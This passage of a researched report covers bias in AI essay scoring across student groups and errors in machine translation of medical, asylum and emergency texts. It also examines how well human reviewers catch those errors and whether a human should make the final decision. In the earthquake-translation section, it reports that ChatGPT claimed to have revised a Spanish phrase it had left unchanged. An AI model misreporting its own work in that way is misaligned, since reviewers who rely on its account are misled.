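ETS, the American organisation that runs the TOEFL English test and the GRE test for graduate school, has made such comparisons for years with e-rater, its feature-based engine. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) examined differences by gender, ethnicity and country. According to The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, a study from that year found that e-rater tended to give TOEFL candidates from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than examiners did. Some candidates may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which the software rewarded while examiners noticed that the essays were off-topic. If so, the examiners were right, and construct-irrelevant variance had raised the candidates' machine scores.

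Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, studied notable differences of the same kind for certain demographic groups on the GRE. (This is David Williamson, not the Williamson who wrote the Ofqual paper.) ETS uses e-rater on its own only for practice tests, and combines its marks with human ones in real exams.

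With a language model, the difference went the other way. In a June 2024 draft that The Hechinger Report obtained, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. They gave it the examiners' scoring guide but no marked examples (zero-shot scoring). On a scale of 1 to 6, examiners averaged 3.7 and GPT-4o averaged 2.8. On average, GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students each about 0.9 of a mark lower than the examiners did, and Asian American students about 1.1 lower (3.2 instead of 4.3).

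Johnson and Zhang wrote that this "doesn't seem fair", but they didn't know the cause. The worked example offers a possible cause unrelated to ethnicity. Examiners gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three, so it was compressing marks at the top of the scale. This lowers marks most for whichever group writes the best essays, and Asian American students had the highest human average. Raw averages aren't enough to distinguish this effect from bias. Either way, a strong writer gets a lower mark than the essay deserves, so the finding still matters to a teacher who uses the tool.

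Models trained on human marks gave different results again. One based on BERT, an older language model, gave Asian American students higher marks than examiners did on a reading test. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained a model called XLNet on human marks for persuasive essays. It agreed strongly with the examiners, but according to Yang and colleagues, its internal representation of the essays contained information about the students' demographic groups. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues, which found that GPT-4's marking bias did not vary significantly by gender or first language.

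### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues tested whether a prompted model can tell a writer's background from an essay and whether this goes along with biased marking. They gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by US students on six topics. In one session it guessed whether each writer was a native speaker of English, and in a separate session it marked the essay.

When the guess was right, first-language background explained 5.5% of the variation in marking errors, or 9.3% after allowing for the human mark. GPT-4o's average error was about 0.21 marks larger for non-native writers. When the guess was wrong or the model was uncertain, the corresponding percentages were not statistically significant. There was little sign of gender bias.

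These results are weaker than they sound. GPT-4o guessed the language background correctly 82% of the time on average, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers. On five of the six topics, a program that always answered "native" would have been right more often. The sixth topic, distance learning, supplied 374 of the 561 non-native essays, so it strongly affects the overall result. On that topic GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, against 75% for always answering "native", so it was detecting real signs of language background. But essays that are recognisably non-native may also be harder to mark, and since the guess and the mark came from separate sessions, nothing shows that one influenced the other. The average error also doesn't show whether non-native writers' marks were too low or too high.

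In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark about 5,200 essays by US school students, giving it a marked example for each score and the percentage of essays at each score. For every group they tested, the difference between the average machine mark and the average human mark was small or negligible, and they called the bias "minimal".

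Burleigh and colleagues found a gap of 0.71 standard deviations between GPT-4o's marks for Asian or Pacific Islander students and its marks for Black students, and a gap of 0.34 between English learners and other students. But these gaps are within the machine's own marks, and the human marks showed similar patterns. Telling bias from a true difference in writing would require comparing essays of equal quality, which they suggest as a next step. Whether a difference counts as "minimal" also depends on the threshold. Burleigh and colleagues treated differences below 0.5 standard deviations as too small to matter in practice, and that threshold is five times the limit that Nesbitt and Quesen mention.

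*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, on 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 for each of 11 first languages. Gayed scored the essays with Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, after training it further on 480 other essays marked by humans. The public data give only each essay's band (low, medium or high), not the examiners' exact marks, so Gayed compared the model's marks for essays in the same band.

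Speakers of European languages got higher marks than speakers of East Asian languages in every band. In the medium band the gap was 0.33 of a mark on a scale that runs to 5, which is enough to change the result for an essay near a boundary. Among essays that examiners had placed in the high band, the model gave the same band to 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers, a serious failure by the standard of equalized odds. The model also moved about half of the low-band essays by speakers of European languages up a band, compared with a third of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

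The last column of the table gives the average difference between the model's marks for a language group and its marks for all essays in the same band, in standard deviations.

| First language | Essays that examiners put in the high band | Model's marks compared with others in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
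| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern. Korean speakers wrote 56 of the 480 training essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52, but the model's marks moved in opposite directions for the two groups. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may respond to traces of the first language that the test isn't meant to penalise. Or the bands may be too coarse, so that within the medium band, German speakers mostly wrote essays worth 3.5 and Japanese speakers mostly wrote essays worth 2.5.

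The languages fall in nearly the same order in both columns of figures, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Coarse bands would produce this result, because a group with many essays in the high band probably also has many near the top of the medium band. The correlation therefore supports the innocent explanation, but it doesn't settle the matter, since a model that marked essays according to how speakers of each language usually perform would give the same order. To decide between the two explanations, someone would need the examiners' exact marks or a re-marked sample.

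Gayed describes an earlier study in which Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) found a similar pattern with a different model. They trained GPT-3.5 on human marks and tested it on 880 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. It gave all four groups higher marks than the examiners did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. Gayed takes the similarity as a sign that the cause lies in the writing and not in one particular model. That seems right, but both studies used the same collection of essays with the same coarse bands, so their agreement doesn't show that the cause is bias.

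Evidence on dialect is thinner. Most US datasets record a student's race, but Black students don't all use African American Language, and those who do may not use it in an exam. A small average difference for Black students could therefore hide a large penalty for the few who write in dialect.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), in which language models rated tweets on positive and negative traits on a scale of 1 to 5. For positive traits, tweets in African American Vernacular English got low ratings (1 or 2) more often than tweets in standard English in 83.3% of instances, and tweets in standard English got high ratings (4 or 5) more often in 91.7% of instances. Rating traits in a tweet is very different from marking an essay against a scheme, but a model with this tendency might well show it when applying loosely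 worded criteria such as "mature style".

Another study, *Fairness-aware artificial intelligence tutoring for multilingual learners*, examined feedback rather than marks. It found no significant difference in the length or readability of a GPT model's comments to students with five different first languages. However, the effect size for readability was 0.13, which isn't negligible, so the study may have had too few students to detect a difference. The paper warns that the result doesn't show the model to be fair. Alghamdi and Alghizzi similarly judge the evidence on fairness across the field to be underdeveloped, and they warn that a system can appear fair because the comparison between groups wasn't sensitive enough.

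The direction of the difference has varied between systems. E-rater favoured candidates from East Asia, while Gemma gave East Asian speakers lower marks than others in the same band. So an exam board can't assume that a correction made for one system will work for another.

### Human markers and the marks machines learn from

Examiners are harder to test with these measures, because their marks are the standard. Subtracting the human average from itself gives zero for every group, however biased the examiners are. In the data Burleigh and colleagues used, the examiners had received anti-bias training but still gave Asian and Pacific Islander students slightly higher marks than Black students. The difference may reflect unequal schooling, biased marking or both, and we can't tell which from the averages.

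Researchers therefore need some other standard. An experiment could give one group of examiners the original essay and another group a version with the dialect forms changed to standard English. If the first group's marks averaged 3.6 and the second group's 4.0, the dialect lowered the student's mark by 0.4, and the mark scheme would show whether it should have. Researchers can also measure the dialect itself. Nesbitt and Quesen describe a 2023 study that used software to build an index of African American English features in answers from a large US assessment. With an index like this, researchers can check whether students who use more of these features get lower marks, though they would still have to allow for the quality of the answers. Speaking tests probably carry a greater risk, since an examiner hears the candidate's accent before judging anything else.

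A machine trained on human marks can learn whatever bias the marks contain. Suppose a training set includes 200 dialect essays that deserved a 4, but examiners gave each of them a 3. The training procedure rewards the model for matching the examiners, so it learns to give such essays a 3. The model only needs to find features that go with lower marks, so nobody has to tell it to penalise dialect or even label the essays as dialect.

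When the exam board compares the machine with the examiners, the agreement on these essays is perfect and the standardized mean difference for dialect writers is zero. A fairer machine that gave the essays 4 would differ from the examiners by a whole mark and fail the check. Comparing writers of equal true score doesn't help if researchers estimate that score from the same examiners' marks. Averaging the marks of more examiners evens out individual harshness or leniency, but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Nesbitt and Quesen accept that the checks they recommend are inadequate if the human markers were biased.

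According to Williamson, feature-based engines, networks trained on marked answers and fine-tuned language models can all learn bias from human marks. A prompted language model can't, because it hasn't trained on the examiners' marks, but it can have bias from its other training data. A fine-tuned language model can get bias from both sources. The difference is less clear-cut in practice, because users often include a few marked essays in the prompt, and these presumably influence the marks the model gives.

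Some remedies come before any machine is involved. Nesbitt and Quesen recommend that mark schemes allow for the different ways students from different backgrounds may show what they know, and that the sample answers used to train examiners come from all groups of students. For the proverb essay, this could be as simple as a note in the mark scheme on whether a saying counts as support.

Teachers already worry about these problems. In *Educators weigh promise, risks of AI scoring tools for writing*, Rivedal reports on a study by WIDA, which tests the English of more than two million US students each year. After focus groups with 16 educators, the researchers surveyed 738 educators in 32 states about automated scoring of multilingual students' writing. Respondents often raised concerns about bias related to linguistic background and about the writing styles students bring from their home languages.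 They also trusted software to be more consistent than people and liked the idea of quick feedback.

WIDA had not adopted an automated system, and many teachers had little experience with one, so the survey shows their expectations rather than problems they had seen. They trusted a machine to be consistent, but it could consistently take a mark off every essay written in dialect. They also wanted extensive piloting and the option of human scoring. A pilot that only compared the machine with WIDA's current markers would miss any bias the two share.

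## What counts as a human final judgement, and whether reviewers catch errors

The teachers in the WIDA survey wanted the option of human scoring, but a person can take part in a decision without being able to improve it. For example, the clerk who makes the final decision to send out the Polish hospital letter can't read it.

A final judgement is the decision to release a translation or award a mark, made by someone who is able and authorised to change the machine's output. The reviewer must know both cultures or, for an exam, the subject. The reviewer must also see the source text or the student's full answer, have enough time to compare it with the output, have the authority to overrule the machine, and face no penalty for doing so. If any of these five conditions is not met, the result is a nominal review, in which a person signs off the result without a real chance to change it.

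### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose the asylum applicant whose form lists no brothers says in her interview that her *bhai* hid her for a week, and the machine translates this as "my brother". The office employs a Hindi translator, Meera, to check the translation. She knows that a *bhai* can be a cousin, finds an earlier answer in which the applicant calls the same man her uncle's son, and changes "brother" to "cousin".

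Suppose the office replaces Meera with someone who learned Hindi from a textbook. He compares the two versions, sees that the dictionary translates *bhai* as "brother", and approves the sentence. Carpuat and colleagues point out that professional translators use cultural and subject knowledge as well as language skills, and ask for a brief saying who will read the translation and why. A bilingual employee without the training or the brief may not know what to look for.

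If Meera sees only the English, she will find nothing to correct in "My brother hid me for a week." Carpuat and colleagues cite evidence that people who know only one of the languages can still revise machine output when they have background knowledge or alternative translations. These aids may help them repair a garbled sentence, but give them no reason to suspect a fluent one. Seeing that sentence alone in both languages wouldn't be enough either, because the uncle's son appears three pages earlier.

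A reviewer who has to check 60 translated interviews in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. She can read the English and query odd phrases, but she doesn't have time to check a word that looks fine against earlier answers. Some grading takes far longer. Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* that assessors typically spend three to four hours on one trainee teacher's portfolio of lesson plans, pupils' work and reflections. An assessor with twenty minutes could do little more than approve a summary.

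If Meera has no authority to change the translation, she can spot the error about the cousin but only comment on it, and a manager who reads no Hindi decides whether to act. A penalty for making changes can have the same effect, even if she is allowed to change any word. If the office counts every change against her speed target, she will probably stop making changes when nobody would notice that they were missing.

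Examiners can face a similar penalty if their board retrains those whose marks differ too much from those of its checking software. If the software undermarks essays in dialect, this policy penalises the examiners who mark them fairly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, mentions agencies that require staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval before overriding a system. This leaves a useful record but makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing.

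Organisations also use spot checks, statistical monitoring and review on appeal, which involve people but leave most individual decisions to the machine. In a spot check, a person judges only the letters in the sample. Statistical monitoring can expose a faulty batch, but an unfair mark for one student barely changes the average.

On appeal, a qualified person may well make a real judgement, but only if someone asks and only after the organisation has released the result. Green objects that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask, and that a remedy can come too late. This is a bigger problem in translation than in grading, because a student who expected a 19 and got a 12 has a reason to appeal, while a patient who sees only the Polish letter doesn't know that anything is wrong.

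### The earthquake instructions

A reviewer can meet most of the conditions and still miss a dangerous error. In the preprint *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (latest version August 2026), Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym tested translations of advice on surviving an earthquake. In October 2024 they used a one-line instruction to have GPT-4o translate an 892-word text from an Australian state government's website into Chinese and Spanish. They then cut the text to 442 words, keeping the passages that the model seemed to have translated badly.

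The readers were Chinese-speaking master's students in translation in Melbourne and Spanish-speaking undergraduates in Tarragona. They first read the translation without the English text and answered multiple-choice questions about what it told them to do.

| English instruction | Understood the Chinese correctly | Understood the Spanish correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a doorway (unless it is load-bearing and close) | 66% | 44% |
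| Hold on | not asked | 79% |
| Take cover | 94% | not asked |
| Proceed cautiously (in a car, after the shaking) | not asked | 25% |
| Keep a simple list of what to do | 46% | not asked |

The doorway instruction means people shouldn't shelter under a door frame, because many frames are too weak to protect them. The Spanish translation used *puerta*, which usually means the door itself. Of the Spanish readers, 19% thought they shouldn't open a door and 27% thought they shouldn't go through one. More people misread "proceed cautiously", but most of them thought it meant staying put and being careful, which is fairly safe.

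The researchers then gave the students the English text, told them that a machine had produced the translation, and asked them to revise it. Only 13% of the Spanish group, six or seven people, changed the doorway instruction. The rest left it unchanged, even though they had the English text and had just answered a question about that sentence.

Some students may have understood the instruction and thought the sentence good enough to leave, so the 13% who revised it isn't a pure detection rate. But 56% had misunderstood it or weren't sure. If the same students completed both parts, at least 43% of the group left the sentence unchanged without having understood it, even if everyone who revised it came from that 56%.

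Next, the researchers asked ChatGPT to list the features of the best warning texts in each language and to revise its translation accordingly. The revision used *marco de puerta*, "door frame", which corrected an error that most of the students had left. But ChatGPT was no substitute for a competent reviewer, because it left the Chinese for "drop to the ground" and the Spanish for "proceed cautiously" unchanged, and its reply listed the Spanish phrase as changed.

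Students were also poor at judging these revisions. Of the Spanish speakers who hadn't changed the doorway instruction, 46% said they should have thought of the machine's correction, but 30% called it unjustified. The revised Chinese doorway instruction was still ambiguous, but 44% of the Chinese speakers considered it better than their own version and another 27% thought it was as good. Ayvazyan and colleagues suspect that its natural style hid its imprecision. This fits research cited by Carpuat and colleagues, in which clumsy wording lowered readers' trust more than wrong meaning did.

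The results provide little evidence of how often professionals would miss such errors in ordinary texts, because the readers were students and the researchers had deliberately packed the text with likely errors, which may have made any one of them harder to notice. By April 2025, the same basic instruction produced "frame of a door" in Spanish, so this error no longer occurred, but the problem with "drop" remained.

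The participant counts also don't match. The text gives 62 Chinese speakers, but the table of results gives 65. Both give 55 Spanish speakers, but their answers to each single-choice question add up to only 47 or 48. The 44% therefore seems to be 21 students out of 48, and with a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 30% to 58%.

The figures for "drop to the ground" are harder to use. The Chinese translation can mean lying face down, which is dangerous in an earthquake. According to the text, 69 of the Chinese group's responses included that position, but 69 responses are listed as correct in the table.

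The study also had no group that translated the text from scratch. Some of these students might have written *puerta* themselves, so we can't tell whether they missed the error because a machine had made it.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees, whether a person or a machine produced it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. Green describes two forms of automation bias. People may fail to act because the system gave no warning, as when a translator doesn't check a sentence that the software didn't flag. Or they may follow the system against the evidence, as when an examiner accepts the system's mark of 12 for a script that plainly deserves 19.

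In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested both effects on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the exercise's five elements were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four elements right, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw one with only one element right, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked them for their own mark.

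A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been three marks off. The teachers' own marks were still an average of 1.39 away from the fair mark when a harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 away when it supposedly came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and subject, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 marks, or 22%, compared with the human label.

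For lenient marks, the average gap was 1.93 with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

The teachers only had to count the correct elements, yet even under the human label they stayed far from the fair mark. Anchoring probably explains some of this, but no group marked without seeing a 5, and some teachers may dislike giving a pupil 2 out of 10. The AI label's effect on harsh marks is easier to interpret because only the label differed.

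The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give an exam board no reason to think that the examiners most confident with technology will be its best reviewers.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI system as more able when it was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated colleagues as more able in both situations. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had marked the exercise, so some teachers may have been justifying a mark they had already given.

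Anchoring could matter most for very good and very weak students. The University of Cambridge describes research in which AI systems marked university essays too close to the middle of the scale. On average, every system gave several points less to an essay that examiners had given 75 out of 100, and several points more to one they had given 50. An examiner who sees the machine's mark first would therefore tend to mark the best essays too low. If examiners also behave like the Greek teachers, they would be less willing to correct those harsh marks than if a colleague had given them.

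Software can anchor an examiner's judgement without suggesting a mark. The University of Zurich warns that software that sorts unmarked answers into groups, such as those containing an expected keyword, could influence the examiner. Quality estimation may have a similar effect on translators, who could check flagged segments more carefully and the rest less carefully.

Deferring to a machine isn't always a bias, though. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins discusses an experiment whose designers told participants that a model was 85% accurate, when it was 66.5% accurate on the test data. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information chosen to deceive them. An examiner also has a good reason to give the software's mark some weight if the exam board says that the software marks as well as a senior examiner. This objection applies less to the Greek experiment,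 because those teachers could see for themselves which elements were right.

### What professional translators find in medical texts

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators scored hospital discharge instructions without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated them. The study covered 148 sections in each language, from 34 complete sets of instructions. The table shows how many contained an error that could affect the patient's care.

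| Language | AI, sections | Professional, sections | AI, complete sets | Professional, complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

These scorers were looking for errors, with no target to meet, and they found many. This suggests that qualified people can catch errors when an organisation lets them. More than half of the Chinese sets of professional translations also contained at least one serious error, so a hospital can't assume that a letter is correct just because a translator produced it.

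The reviewer's job also varies by language. In Somali, almost every section needs correction, so post-editing would amount to translating again. In Spanish, more than nine in ten sections are fine, so the reviewer may stop expecting errors.

Post-editors also leave errors. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares the output of three translation systems with two edited versions, one by translators and one by subject experts. Some types of error were among the most frequent in all five versions. The categories include specialist terms replaced by ordinary words, which a translator might miss, and overly literal translations, which a subject expert might miss. This is one reason to have both a translator and a subject expert check a medical text.

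In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, experts reviewed radiology reports that the translation tool DeepL had translated from German into English. The researchers also trained a model to predict which segments the experts would edit. Such a model could save reviewers time, but it learned from the experts' corrections, not from patient outcomes. If the experts all missed the same kind of error, the model would learn to miss it too. Also, only 30 reports were read by several experts.

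### What might help reviewers catch more

One promising method is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's algorithm-assisted decisions, though the experiments didn't involve essays or translations. In grading, an examiner might mark a script, record a 19, and only then see the machine's mark of 12. The gap gives the examiner a reason to look again, and comparing the recorded mark with the final one shows whether the examiner changed it after seeing the machine's. But the exam board still has to pay for full human marking.

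The method is harder to use in translation, because a translator who has already translated the text doesn't need the machine's version. The reviewer could instead read the source first and note what its culture-specific items mean, which takes less work. Meera would write "*bhai*: cousin" before she saw the machine's "my brother". Nobody seems to have tested this on people, but short notes of this kind helped the language model that judged translations for Han and colleagues.

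Two independent marks can also expose mistakes by the examiner. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares human and GPT marks on 70 handwritten exams with six questions each, to find inconsistent marking by either. It cites evidence that earlier experiences with a student affect later marks, and that examiners mark differently before and after lunch. A machine's mark, which isn't influenced by past experience with the student, could reveal such lapses. But if the examiner and the machine both mark a dialect essay too low, their marks agree, so no one reviews the essay again.

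Researchers have also registered plans for two experiments that should give better evidence on the order of marking. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, teachers mark with no AI suggestion, a suggested mark, or a suggested mark and reasons, and some of the suggestions are deliberately wrong. The Greek experiment had no group without a suggested mark. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, teachers mark the same script under different students' names, with or without an AI tool, which could show whether the tool reduces bias or adds to it.

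Explanations help reviewers less than one might expect. Green reports studies in which explanations didn't improve people's use of algorithmic predictions, and some in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Whether an explanation helps probably depends on whether the reviewer can check it. A comment such as "The argument lacks depth" gives an examiner nothing to check, whereas a quotation from the essay lets the examiner see whether the criticism is true.

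Ersozlu and colleagues built their system around this kind of check. It drafts feedback on trainee teachers' portfolios and must support each point with a citation or an exact excerpt. The system encourages assessors to verify the feedback and asks them to explain any disagreement. Assessors make the final decision. The researchers report that the system saved time, reduced perceived workload and made moderation (in which assessors compare and align their judgements) more consistent and fair.

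However, only six assessors took part, and they marked different portfolios with and without AI, so the researchers don't claim that the AI caused the improvement. Six people are also too few to show how often assessors would catch a bad suggestion. A shorter marking time could mean that the assessors spent less time searching for evidence or that they checked less.

Separating AI corrections by type may help translators check them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, interviewed six professionals. One complained that AI tools often rewrite everything at once, so he couldn't tell what kind of change they had made and had to recheck the text. The researchers built a tool that makes separate suggestions for seven aspects of quality, including accuracy, terminology, style and suitability for the audience. In a test with 30 licensed English–Chinese translators, it cut the time taken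 by 33.8% compared with an ordinary chatbot, and the translators said it made problems easier to inspect.

The final translations also improved, but Wang and colleagues measured their quality with BLEU and COMET, which are poor at detecting cultural errors. The tool may help translators catch such errors, but these scores can't show whether it does.

A second reviewer might catch what the first one missed. In *Machine Translation of Public Health Materials From English to Chinese*, an older experiment on health leaflets, at least two translators corrected each of 25 documents so that the researchers could check their consistency. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of errors, two will catch 91%. In practice they would catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everybody and each reviewer may relax, believing the other is checking. Training also helps somewhat, but according to Green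 it doesn't eliminate automation bias.

### Ten thousand letters

The following figures illustrate the effect of these choices. They are hypothetical, since none of these experiments measured how many errors reviewers catch in official letters. Suppose a public body sends out 10,000 machine-translated letters, 200 of which contain one serious cultural error each. A careful reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the letters they read, and a hurried one catches 20%. The body could also use software to route a quarter of the letters, containing 60% of the errors, to careful reviewers.

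| Arrangement | Letters a person reads | Errors in those letters | Errors caught | Errors that reach readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Hurried review | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Review of the routed quarter | 2,500 | 120 | 84 | 116 |
| Random 10% check | 1,000 | 20 | 14 | 186 |

Hurried review lets through 44 more errors than carefully reviewing the routed quarter, even though someone looks at every letter. It might not save much time either. If a careful review takes ten minutes and a hurried one takes two, reviewing the routed quarter takes about 417 hours and hurrying through everything takes about 333.

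The result for the routed quarter depends heavily on the 60% figure. Quality estimation did poorly on cultural errors in Han and colleagues' tests. If it picked letters no better than chance, the quarter would contain only 50 of the errors. Careful reviewers would catch 35 of them, and 165 would reach readers, slightly more than with hurried review. A body that wants to use routing would therefore need to measure how well its software finds cultural errors in particular.

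The random check prevents the least harm, but the body can use it to estimate how common errors are. The estimate would be too low because reviewers miss some errors. They would find 14 in 1,000 letters, or 1.4%, when the true rate is 2%. The body could correct for this by slipping letters with known errors into the reviewers' work and measuring what share they catch.

### When review makes a weak system look safe

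Only two of the four arrangements, full review and hurried review, would let the body say that a person checks every letter, and the public couldn't tell from that statement which one was in use. This is close to Green's main argument, that requiring human oversight can make people accept a system they ought to reject.

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stress that staff must be able to use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An official can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by approving whatever the machine produces.

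Discretion often fails too, because people override the machine in the wrong cases. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and their decisions have often been harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. But child welfare staff in one US county overrode many of their system's errors.

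The documents don't define "meaningful" involvement precisely, but Green draws three requirements from them. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on the system. He objects that being able to disagree doesn't make people disagree in the right cases, that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that people give more weight to whatever the system emphasises even if they try not to.

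Green argues that requiring human oversight does harm if the oversight doesn't work. The requirement gives officials and the public a false sense of security about a faulty system, and lets the people who chose the system pass the blame to the staff who operate it. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that review isn't real. But Green says that if staff constantly need to override a system, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

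Green's evidence applies only partly to translation. Most of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. Meera can compare the English with the Hindi to check whether "brother" is right. Green also argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, so it is odd to ask people to correct them. But a public body may choose machine translation because it is cheap or fast, and a qualified translator may know things about the reader's culture that the machine gets wrong.

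The argument applies much better to the clerk who can't read Polish, and to an examiner whose job is to approve marks nobody can explain. Essay marking in general lies somewhere in between, because the examiner can check the mark against the whole essay, but examiners can reasonably disagree about what an essay deserves.

Green proposes that agencies justify a system in writing before they adopt it, including evidence that any human oversight works, and use it only after public review and approval. The body with 10,000 letters would then have to test its reviewers on letters with known errors before sending any real ones. If the reviewers caught only 20% of the errors, the body couldn't cite their signatures as a safeguard, and would have to give them more time, find better reviewers or stop using machine translation for those letters.

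## Arguments for and against requiring a human to decide

Green objects to human oversight that doesn't work. Meera's oversight is effective, at least for the word *bhai*, but whether an asylum office should have to employ someone like her is a separate question. Four arguments support requiring it. None of them supports review in name only, because a clerk who can't read the Polish letter can't judge what it means or explain it to the patient.

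### Understanding

1. To translate a sentence or mark an essay well, one has to judge what the words mean.
2. Judging what words mean requires understanding them.
3. Machines don't understand words.
4. Therefore a person should make the final decision.

Williamson accepts the third premise. In her account, large language models can write like people but lack "true semantic understanding". Some philosophers would disagree, saying that a machine understands words if it always uses them correctly. Opponents of the argument don't need to settle that question. They can reply that a patient needs the right instruction about her blood thinner, whether or not the translator understood it, and that pocket calculators give right answers without understanding numbers.

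Doctors and philosophers have a similar dispute over whether medical AI must be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 publications on the question and finds no consensus and no trend towards one. It names London as a leading opponent of the requirement. He puts accuracy above explanation and argues that only this priority fits the way evidence-based medicine already works.

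Relying on accuracy is a problem because nobody can test a system on every sentence it will process. Meera knows how Hindi speakers talk about their relatives, so we can expect her to handle a kinship term that no test included. A system's score is mainly evidence of how well it handles texts like those in the test. In Yuan and colleagues' study, some models picked the right translation of a phrase from a list and then mistranslated the same phrase, which would be odd in a person who understood it.

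Understanding therefore matters as a sign of reliability in cases that testing can't cover. This makes the argument strong for asylum interviews, where any saying may come up, and weak for weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same sentences. The argument also rules out many human reviewers. The reviewer with textbook Hindi still gets *bhai* wrong, so the argument supports requiring cultural knowledge rather than a human.

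### Answerability

1. If a decision could seriously harm someone, we owe that person reasons, from somebody who has something to lose if the decision was careless.
2. Software can produce sentences that read like reasons, but it has nothing to lose.
3. Therefore a person must make the decision.

The need for someone to be responsible doesn't by itself show that a human must decide each case. The head of a cannery is responsible for every tin without tasting each one, and the head of an exam board could be responsible for its marking software in the same way. She could publish its error rates and lose her job if they were too high.

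A student who asks why her essay got 12 wants to hear about her essay. The head of the exam board can explain why the board bought the grading software and how often it agrees with examiners, but neither is a reason for giving this essay 12. Someone could read the essay after the student complains, but that person would be giving reasons for their own mark, which might be 15. This is a fairly good argument for having a person award the mark in the first place.

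The argument from answerability is weaker for translation. A translator can compare the English letter with the Polish afterwards and show exactly what went wrong, whether a person or a machine produced the Polish. The hospital would need to have a translator available, but answerability alone wouldn't require the translator to approve every letter.

### Contestability

1. Anyone whose future depends on a decision should be able to challenge it.
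2. To judge a challenge, a reviewer needs an account of how the first decision came about.
3. Nobody can give such an account of a mark from an opaque system.
4. Therefore a person must make the first decision.

Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, used a version of this argument when he warned MPs that reviews would be "complex and difficult" after AI marking. In the transcript, the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026), he calls it a principle of natural justice that students can ask for "a different human being" to look at their work. He asked what it would mean for all the other candidates marked by the same algorithms, including those who hadn't requested a review, if that person decided the AI was wrong about one answer.

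In a hypothetical exam with 40,000 scripts, a reviewer finds that one student lost two marks because the first marker treated a proverb as irrelevant. The exam board would have to look again at about 400 scripts if that marker was one of 100 examiners, or at all 40,000 if it was the software.

On the other hand, if the software always gives the same script the same mark, the board can rerun it on any script, with and without the proverb, and measure how far the fault extends. It can't do that with an examiner, who now knows about the mistake and will mark differently. The shared error that worries Bauckham is a serious problem for a board with results due in August, but one successful appeal against software could correct the marks of students who never appealed, which could make the outcome fairer.

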